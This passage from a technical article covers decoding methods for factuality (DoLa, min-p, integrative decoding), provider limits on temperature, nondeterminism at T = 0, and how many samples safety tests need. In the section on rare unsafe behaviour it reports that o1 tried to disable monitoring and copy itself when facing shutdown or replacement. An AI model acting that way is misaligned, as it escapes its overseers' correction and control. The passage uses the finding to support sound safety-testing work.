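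At each step, DoLa picks the early layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's, and scores each token by

$$F(x) = \log \frac{q_{\text{last}}(x)}{q_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

The method considers only tokens with at least 10% of the top token's probability in the last layer, because a very unlikely token can still have a huge ratio of last-layer to early-layer probability. Suppose the last layer gives "Seattle" 50% and "Olympia" 40%, and the early layer gives them 50% and 5%. The ratios are 1 for "Seattle" and 8 for "Olympia", so after rescaling to add up to 100%, "Olympia" has a probability of 89%.

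Chuang and colleagues tested the original LLaMA models on TruthfulQA. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points, and generation took at most 8% longer. But with the 33-billion-parameter model, the share of truthful answers fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The share that were both truthful and informative still rose because the model replied "I have no comment", which counts as truthful but not informative, to 8.2% of the questions, down from 38.1%.

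Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested DoLa on ten models and found a flaw in the original scoring of multiple-choice answers. Chuang and colleagues had added up the layer differences without converting them into probabilities, which can favour an answer because of its length. On one measure, DoLa had appeared to raise the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA's score from 0.41 to 0.64, but the score with DoLa was 0.52 after the correction.

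Only that LLaMA model and Pythia 6.9B, another early open model, clearly improved on TruthfulQA. The other eight models stayed about the same or got worse. For example, Qwen 2 72B chose the right answer 39% of the time with DoLa and 44% without it. Poor settings probably don't explain this, because the researchers tuned DoLa for each model. They also found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers start to rise at the same layer, so subtracting an earlier layer does little to separate them.

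Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) also found almost no benefit from DoLa when they tested free-text answers in *Integrative Decoding*. On six chat models, DoLa's combined TruthfulQA score was within 1.6 points of greedy decoding's. DoLa's original results therefore seem to be specific to a few early models. Variants continue to appear, such as the one in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026), which follows the original test protocol, including the LLaMA models. Gains on those models would be weak evidence of gains on newer ones.

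### The dispute over min-p sampling

The dispute over min-p sampling, one of the truncation rules introduced earlier, shows how hard it is to compare decoding methods fairly. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p improved both the quality and the diversity of text, and their paper received the 18th-highest review score at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reanalysed the data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and concluded that the evidence did not support the claimed improvements.

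Part of the dispute concerns the human ratings. Participants had rated min-p, top-p and plain sampling, but the original paper left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the total. It also pooled all the conditions, including one in which top-p had an unusually strict setting of 0.1, into a single test. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests. Min-p was significantly better in five, but in only one after they corrected for the number of tests. Some correction is necessary, because 12 independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false positive.

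The reanalysis also found that an evaluation with a language model as judge tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and ten times as many as for plain sampling. Even if all the methods are equally good, when chance shifts each measured score by about one point, the best of ten settings will look 1.5 points better on average than a single setting. Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Decoded*, found that the best settings vary by model and task, so using the same settings everywhere wouldn't make the comparison fair either.

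Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested each method with the same number of settings on the GSM8K mathematics problems. They covered nine model sizes, base and fine-tuned versions, and 31 temperatures, and averaged three runs per setting to reduce sampling noise. Min-p performed about as well as the alternatives. With a different prompt format, it outperformed them on two of 12 models.

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human evaluation. They had discovered that the software in their first one applied temperature after truncation, so truncation kept the same tokens at every temperature. In the earlier three-token example, top-p at $p = 0.9$ and $T = 2$ would keep only A and B under that order, instead of all three. When they applied temperature first, they reported dramatic differences at high temperatures. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p had an advantage only in conditions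 where its own ratings were lower than at more moderate settings.

Both sides can be right, since a truncation rule has more to remove at high temperatures. At $T = 1$ or below, the choice between min-p and top-p probably matters little for accuracy. The dispute was about stories and mathematics, so it provides no evidence about scope.

### Keeping what several samples agree on

Self-consistency takes several samples and returns the most common answer. It works well for mathematics or multiple-choice questions, where a program can easily tell whether two answers match. Minimum Bayes risk decoding, which Eikema and Aziz used for translation, extends the idea to free text. From a set $S$ of samples, it returns the one with the highest average similarity $u$ to the others:

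$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in S} \; \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{y' \in S} u(y, y')$$

If $u$ is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, this is a simple vote. The method has to return a complete sample, including any errors in it. Other methods work with smaller units. *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses* (2024) builds an answer by repeatedly sampling and selecting sentences, while *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (2024) splits the samples into individual facts.

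Integrative decoding, from Cheng and colleagues, combines the samples while the model writes a new answer:

1. The model generates several responses, in the main tests at $T = 0.7$.
2. A program makes one new prompt for each response. It contains the original question, that response and a request to answer the question again.
3. The model processes all the new prompts in parallel. At each step, decoding adds up the log-probabilities that a token has under the different prompts, and picks the token with the highest total.
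4. The program appends that token to every prompt, and the process continues until the answer is complete.

With $r_j$ as the sampled responses and $x$ as the question, the rule for each token is

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\max_{y_t} \sum_{j} \log p(y_t \mid x, r_j, x, y_{<t})$$

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Suppose the model is writing a biography of Harry Potter and has reached "Born on". Under two of the three prompts, "July" has a probability of 80% and "May" 10%. Under the third, "July" has 10% and "May" 80%. The products are 0.064 for "July" and 0.008 for "May", so decoding picks "July".

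Cheng and colleagues compared integrative decoding with greedy decoding on six chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4 checked the models' answers to TruthfulQA, their lists of five achievements by computer scientists, and their long descriptions for the LongFact test. The last column gives the number of true facts in each description as a percentage of 128, a fixed target. Each cell shows the result for greedy decoding first and integrative decoding second.

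| Model | TruthfulQA, true and informative | Achievements, correct | LongFact, share of facts that are true | LongFact, true facts out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 48.9% / 55.3% | 16.2% / 17.3% | 88.1% / 89.0% | 75.6% / 77.5% |
| Llama 3 | 51.6% / 62.8% | 26.6% / 42.0% | 90.0% / 92.2% | 70.7% / 77.7% |
| Mistral | 74.7% / 78.4% | 18.6% / 22.6% | 91.2% / 91.8% | 61.1% / 68.5% |
| Qwen 2 | 54.7% / 59.4% | 29.1% / 35.5% | 90.0% / 91.7% | 57.1% / 64.2% |
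| Gemma 2 | 67.1% / 76.3% | 37.2% / 52.4% | 95.7% / 97.1% | 58.3% / 69.7% |
| GLM-4 | 57.2% / 64.5% | 28.7% / 36.2% | 87.2% / 89.2% | 62.7% / 66.4% |

The paper's abstract reports the gains of the best model on each of the three tests (11.2, 15.4 and 8.5 points). Typical gains were smaller, but every model improved on every measure in the table. The method also improved the scores of Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters by 3.3 to 10.5 points on the achievements task. The evidence is stronger than for DoLa because it covers several model families, though it comes from the method's developers.

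The main drawback of integrative decoding is that it is slow. With only four samples, it took 11 times as long per token as greedy decoding, and some of the results used 16 samples. Methods that check individual facts took more than 70 times as long. Asking the model to choose the most consistent response was a little faster than integrative decoding but less reliable, partly because models tended to choose the first response in the list.

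### Which errors survive a vote

Integrative decoding was not tested on summaries of a source document. The velatrin trial, which found a reduction of 6 mmHg in adults over 65, illustrates what could happen there. Suppose a model generates five summaries:

| Sample | Summary |
|---|---|
| 1 | Velatrin lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo in adults over 65. |
| 2 | Velatrin lowered systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than placebo. |
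| 3 | Compared with placebo, velatrin reduced systolic pressure by 6 mmHg. |
| 4 | Velatrin lowered systolic pressure by 9 mmHg more than placebo. |
| 5 | Systolic pressure fell by 6 mmHg more on velatrin than on placebo. |

A vote on each detail removes the invented 9 mmHg, because four samples have the correct number. It also removes "in adults over 65", which appears in only one sample. The result is equivalent to sample 2. Every statement in it matches the trial, but it omits the patients' age.

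More samples make both effects stronger. If each summary has a 20% chance of containing the wrong number, a majority of five summaries will contain it about 6% of the time, and a majority of 15 about 0.4% of the time. A correct qualifier that appears in 20% of summaries would appear in the majority equally rarely, while a single random sample would include it 20% of the time.

Integrative decoding could also remove a qualifier. Suppose that, after "placebo", a full stop has a probability of 90% and "in" has 10% under each of the four prompts with unqualified samples, and the reverse is true under the remaining prompt. When the probabilities are multiplied across the five prompts, the product for the full stop is more than 700 times that for "in", so the sentence ends without the qualifier.

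Voting can also restore a qualifier if the method compares meanings, as in the earlier velatrin example, where three qualified wordings together outweighed the bare claim. But voting can't correct an error that most samples share, just as semantic entropy can't detect an error that all of them share. Pawar and colleagues' results suggest that such errors may be common in summaries.

### Accuracy gained by saying less

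A decoding method can also reduce false statements by leading the model to make fewer statements. Chuang and colleagues tested an older technique, contrastive decoding, which subtracts a smaller model's predictions from those of a larger one. With the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA, it raised the share of truthful answers from 62.5% to 81.5%, but the share of "I have no comment" replies rose from 38.1% to 62.7%.

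The same can happen less visibly in long answers. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, one method had Llama 3 write a new description from what its samples had in common. The share of true facts rose from 90.0% to 92.5%, but the number of true facts per description fell from about 90 to about 61. Integrative decoding avoided this trade-off and raised the number of true facts to about 99.

*SAUCE* (2026), which scores the faithfulness and coverage of conversation summaries separately, found a similar contrast between models. Of four models, GPT-4o wrote the most faithful summaries but covered less detail than the others, so a ranking by faithfulness alone would have favoured less complete summaries. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest coverage and the lowest faithfulness.

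Even counting true facts does not measure scope, because a long list of overgeneralized claims could score well. Detecting a missing limit requires checking whether the summary keeps the limits stated in the source.

In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) try to automate this by intervening on a chosen fact in the source and measuring how much the summary depends on it. They tested the method on 80 pairs of summaries, in which one summary included a given fact and the other omitted it. After they adjusted for harmless paraphrases, its AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.62, not much better than chance. Automatically selecting the summary with the fewest omissions is therefore not yet reliable. A developer who knows in advance which limits matter can more simply check each sample for them. In the velatrin example, checking for the patients' age would select sample 1, which the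 vote rejected.

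## Decoding settings in deployed systems and safety tests

Most of the experiments so far assume that someone can choose a temperature, but in late 2026 the companies that run many leading models reject or ignore the setting. Developers who want more faithful text from these models have to use other controls. Safety testers who collect one greedy answer per prompt may be testing a setting that the deployed model never uses.

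### Which models accept a temperature

The table shows how some widely used models treat a temperature setting. "Reasoning" means text that a model writes to work out a problem before it answers. The OpenAI rows come from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. The rows for Anthropic's Claude models come from the company's *Migration guide*, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* and *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The Gemini rows come from Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* and *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). The last two rows come from DeepSeek's API documentation and Alibaba's model card for Qwen3.

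| Model | What happens to a temperature setting | As of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Usable only with reasoning switched off | November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 | Developers should leave it out | December 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Can cause an error | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 5 | Any value except the default causes an error | August 2026 |
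| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Ignored | July 2026 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Accepted, but Google strongly recommends the default of 1 | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | Ignored | December 2025 |
| Qwen3 (open weights) | Free to set; Alibaba recommends 0.6 with reasoning and 0.7 without | April 2025 |

Some older models still accept other values. For example, a note Anthropic published on November 3, 2026, implies that developers can change the temperature of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

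The usual default temperature is 1. In May 2026, Anthropic's reference page listed a default of 1 and a range from 0 to 1, and advised values near 0 for analytical and multiple-choice tasks. The page also included Claude Opus 4.7, which rejects values near 0. AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page about a model launched in June 2026, gives the exact limits: the temperature must be 1 or unset, and top-p must be at least 0.99 or unset, so developers can cut off at most the last 1% of the probability.

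When a GPT-6 model reasons, OpenAI also has developers remove the request for token probabilities, along with the temperature setting. A developer using GPT-6 Astra therefore can't check how probable a chosen token was, and has to estimate the model's confidence another way, such as by repeated sampling.

### The number sent and the number used

A provider can also accept a temperature and then apply a different one. In the model card for DeepSeek-V3-0324 (March 2025), DeepSeek explained that many developers left the API at its default of 1, although the model worked best at 0.3. The company therefore converted the values:

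$$T_{\text{model}} = \begin{cases} 0.3 \times T_{\text{API}} & \text{if } T_{\text{API}} \le 1 \\ T_{\text{API}} - 0.7 & \text{if } T_{\text{API}} > 1 \end{cases}$$

If three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top token has a probability of 67% at a true temperature of 1. A developer who requested a temperature of 1 from this API would have got 0.3, which raises that probability to 96%. An experiment that compared several providers at "T = 1" could therefore have compared quite different degrees of randomness.

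Settings that a provider silently ignores cause a similar problem. Schmalbach, in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature...*, notes that requests with these settings still succeed, so a developer may not notice that the settings have no effect. He reports that Google says future model generations will return an error. Until then, someone could publish results "at T = 0" from a model that had sampled at its default temperature.

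### Why providers advise against greedy decoding

Providers that advise against low temperatures mainly cite the risk of repetition. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* warns that temperatures below 1 can cause "looping or degraded performance", particularly in complex mathematics and reasoning. Alibaba tells Qwen3 users not to use greedy decoding in reasoning mode, because it can make the model perform worse and repeat itself endlessly. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025, DeepSeek recommended a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 for the same reason.

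This fits the repetition loops that Roig found on long documents. Reasoning models are especially exposed to these loops because they may write thousands of tokens before the answer. DeepSeek also reported in its R1 paper that greedy decoding made scores vary a lot between versions of the model saved during training. It instead sampled 4 to 64 responses per question at $T = 0.6$ and averaged the results.

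None of this advice covers qualifiers. A provider's claim that $T = 0$ makes long reasoning worse is compatible with Peters and Chin-Yee's claim that it preserves the scope of claims in short summaries by older models. No one seems to have tested both effects on the same reasoning model.

Anthropic recommends prompting as a replacement, and Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.6 Flash* recommends changing the amount of reasoning or specifying an output format. These controls don't reproduce the effect of a lower temperature, but an output format could preserve the scope of a claim more directly. A developer could require every summary to give the population, the period and the comparison in separate fields. The model would then have to state a population, though it could still give the wrong age group.

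Models also differ in their default amount of reasoning, often called "effort". In December 2026, Anthropic set the default to high for Claude Fable 5.2 and medium for Claude Opus 5.5. Tests of two models with identical prompts and no explicit settings can therefore differ in effort.

### What ordinary chatbot users can change

Users of the standard ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps don't see a temperature setting. They can usually choose a model and sometimes how long it should reason. Most providers don't publish the temperature their apps use, though DeepSeek stated in March 2025 that its website and app ran V3 at 0.3.

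Some users have lost decoding controls they used to have. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Was temperature and topP removal intentional?*, users asked for the sliders back after they disappeared for Gemini 3.5 Flash. One user replied that the API still accepted the settings. People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can choose any decoding rule.

Users of the apps can still take more samples by asking the same question in several new conversations. If the answers contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence, because fine-tuned models often repeat the same answer whether or not it is right.

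### Why T = 0 does not guarantee identical answers

Greedy decoding often produces different text from the same prompt, even though it involves no random choice. Anthropic notes that a temperature of 0 "never guaranteed identical outputs" on its earlier models.

The cause is rounding combined with shared computers. A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

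A model adds up millions of numbers to compute each logit. To save time, providers process many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software may divide the sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the last digits of the logits. This rarely matters when one token's logit is far above the rest. But if the two highest logits are 12.003 and 12.002, a change of 0.002 can reverse their order, and all later text builds on a different token.

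Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, measured this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They asked a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at $T = 0$, with up to 1,000 tokens per answer. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, then differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

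Many engineers had blamed differences between repeated answers on the parallel processors in graphics chips, which can finish their parts of a calculation in an unpredictable order. Horace He and colleagues argue that the main cause is variation in the batch, because the operations that language models normally use give the same result every time for the same batch. When they rewrote the operations to add numbers in the same order at any batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

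That consistency makes generation slower. In a test with a smaller Qwen3 model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with an improved version of the consistent software. A provider could reasonably accept the slowdown for audits but not for everyday traffic.

### Repeatability and accuracy

The model's two answers for Feynman's birthplace are both correct, because Queens is part of New York City, so its output varied at that point without becoming less accurate. Conversely, a system that always returns "Velatrin lowers blood pressure" is perfectly repeatable but always omits the trial's age limit. Another system might alternate between three wordings that all include "in adults over 65".

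Repeatability doesn't require a low temperature. Computers generate "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a number called a seed. If the logits are exactly the same each time, a developer can sample at $T = 1$ with a fixed seed and get the same text again. This lets engineers investigating an incident reproduce the exact response that caused it.

Repeatable output also makes it easier to compare two prompts, because any difference must come from the prompts. But fixing one seed, or using greedy decoding, shows only one of the responses the model could have given, and that response may be unrepresentative even if it is exactly reproducible.

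### How much refusals vary between samples

Safety tests often check whether a model refuses harmful requests. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested how much a model's decision to refuse depends on chance. Four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters responded to 876 harmful requests at four temperatures from 0 to 1, with five seeds at each, so each model gave 20 responses per request. A larger Llama model judged whether each response was a refusal.

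Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got at least one refusal and at least one compliant answer. Decisions were slightly less consistent at higher temperatures, with the average falling by a few hundredths on an index where 1 means complete consistency. Across all temperatures, a single response agreed with the overall verdict from many responses 92.4% of the time, so a test with one response per request would misjudge about one request in 13.

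The 18% to 28% does not mean that the models complied that often. If a model has a 5% chance of complying with a request each time it is asked, the chance that at least one of 20 responses will comply is 64% ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). That chance would be higher with 100 responses, even if the model's behaviour stayed the same.

Errors by the judge could also explain part of the result. If it mislabelled 1% of responses at random, 18% of requests with consistent responses would appear to get mixed ones over 20 responses ($1 - 0.99^{20}$), which is as high as the lowest figure in the study. An error rate of 1% is plausible, because when Larsen had Claude 3.5 Haiku judge responses too, the two judges agreed only 89% of the time. The errors probably cluster on certain requests with ambiguous responses, which would produce fewer false changes than random errors. The study is good evidence that one response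 per request is too few, but weaker evidence of how many requests get mixed responses.

Other unsafe behaviour can appear in only a small share of runs. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) describes tests by Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI systems. When o1 had a strong goal and found signs that its developers would shut it down, it tried to disable monitoring in 5% of runs. When it found notes about its replacement, it tried in 2% of runs to copy itself elsewhere. A behaviour that occurs in 2% of runs has only an 18% chance of appearing in a test of ten runs, and it takes 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

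Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found that unusual decoding settings can weaken the safeguards of open-weight chat models. Tests at the default settings therefore don't show how such a model behaves when users change those settings.

### What one greedy answer per prompt misses

A failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 should occur about 100 times in a million responses, and large providers handle far more than a million requests. A test that uses greedy decoding can't estimate such a probability, because each prompt yields only a failure or a success, without showing how close the model was to the other outcome.

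How much this matters depends on how the failures are spread across prompts. An overall rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every prompt fails 0.01% of the time, or that one prompt in 10,000 fails every time. The table shows how many failures a tester should expect from 10,000 prompts.

| Source of the failures | One greedy answer per prompt | One sample per prompt at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 0.01% of the time | 0 | About 1 |
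| One prompt in 10,000 always fails | About 1 | About 1 |

In the first case, greedy testing finds nothing, no matter how many prompts the tester adds. Sampling finds about one failure in both cases, so the tester has to repeat the failing prompt to tell them apart. If it fails in 100 out of 100 new samples, the failure is specific to that prompt, and greedy decoding would not have prevented it. If it never fails again, the first failure was probably a rare draw, and a lower temperature might have prevented it.

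Even if a tester sees no failures in $n$ independent samples, the true failure rate could be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

| Samples without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean samples. Even then, the estimate holds only if the test prompts resemble the requests the system will receive.

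### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to estimate such risks from a smaller test. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This differs enormously between prompts. Most of the danger in deployment comes from a few prompts with high probabilities, which a small test is unlikely to include.

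The method looks for a pattern among the worst prompts in the test and extends it. Each probability $p$ is converted to the score $-\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a roughly straight line. This means that the highest probability among $n$ prompts follows

$$-\log p_{\max}(n) \approx a\, n^{-c}$$

where $a$ and $c$ come from fitting the line to the test results.

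Suppose a tester measures how likely each of 1,000 prompts is to produce a harmful answer. The probability is $10^{-12}$ for the 100th worst prompt, $10^{-6}$ for the tenth worst and $10^{-3}$ for the worst. The exponent halves each time the prompts become ten times rarer. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of $10^{-1.5}$, or about 3%, and the worst of 100,000 a probability of $10^{-0.75}$, or about 18%. A test in which no prompt produced a harmful answer more than 0.1% of the time would then point to a serious problem at a larger scale.

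Jones and colleagues found that they could forecast the risk of behaviours including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. They assumed that future prompts would come from the same mix as the test prompts, so the forecasts may fail if people deliberately search for prompts that trigger these behaviours or if the model's users change.

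Greedy decoding would make every elicitation probability look like 0 or 1, so the method can't use it. Sampling can't directly measure a probability as small as $10^{-12}$, but for a specific harmful text, a tester can multiply the probabilities that the model gives to each token in the text. Broader behaviours could take many different forms, so testing for them has to rely more on repeated sampling. Outside testers of GPT-6 Astra can't do the multiplication because OpenAI's API no longer supplies token probabilities, but OpenAI presumably can.

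### How often models guess when they lack the answer

The choice of model can matter much more than decoding settings. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and calculates the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining to answer.

Artificial Analysis put this figure at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 ran at maximum effort and Gemini 4 Carbon ran at high effort.

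Artificial Analysis calls this the "hallucination rate", but it is not the share of all answers that are wrong. Suppose one model answers 90% of the questions correctly and guesses on 59% of the rest, while another answers 40% correctly and guesses on 11% of the rest:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a 59% guessing rate | 90% | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Model with an 11% guessing rate | 40% | 6.6% | 53.4% |

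The second model gives slightly more wrong answers overall, but it guesses far less often when it lacks the right answer. A user who can't check answers needs to know both figures.

The range from 4% to 59% is still large compared with the other figures available. The warning in Omar and colleagues' clinical test reduced errors by 22 percentage points. Roig, who also ranked model choice above temperature, found that overall accuracy differed by a median of about two points between the best and worst temperatures. These studies measured different things, so the figures give only a rough order of importance.

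### What each group would have to test

Providers have the most control over decoding, since they can change the temperature even where their customers can't. A provider could, for example, lower it for medical summaries. It would first need to compare the same model at both temperatures, with many samples per prompt and the usual amount of reasoning. It would also need to count refusals, unfinished answers, invented details and missing qualifiers separately, because one could improve while another got worse, and a single accuracy score might not show either change.

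Developers should first check whether their settings have any effect. One way is to send a prompt with many possible answers, such as a request for a story title, 20 times at $T = 0$ and 20 times at $T = 1$. If the answers vary just as much at both temperatures, the provider probably ignores the setting. If the setting works, the developer can test it on the documents the product will handle.

A developer comparing two decoding settings needs about 200 summaries at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in overgeneralized summaries from 20% to 10%, and about 2,300 at each to detect a drop from 2% to 1%. A new prompt needs a test of the same size, because a plausible instruction can increase overgeneralization, as the request to avoid inaccuracies did in Peters and Chin-Yee's study.

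Evaluators who want to know how a deployed system behaves should use its real settings and take several samples per prompt. They should also report the model version, the date, the effort level and the number of samples, so others can tell whether a later result reflects a change in the model. Greedy answers are still useful for tracking down a particular failure, but not for estimating how often it occurs.

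Users of chatbot apps can't set the temperature, but they can ask for details that a summary is likely to omit, such as who took part in the study, how long it lasted and what the treatment was compared with. They then need to check the reply against the source, because a model that left out the participants' age limit may invent one when asked.
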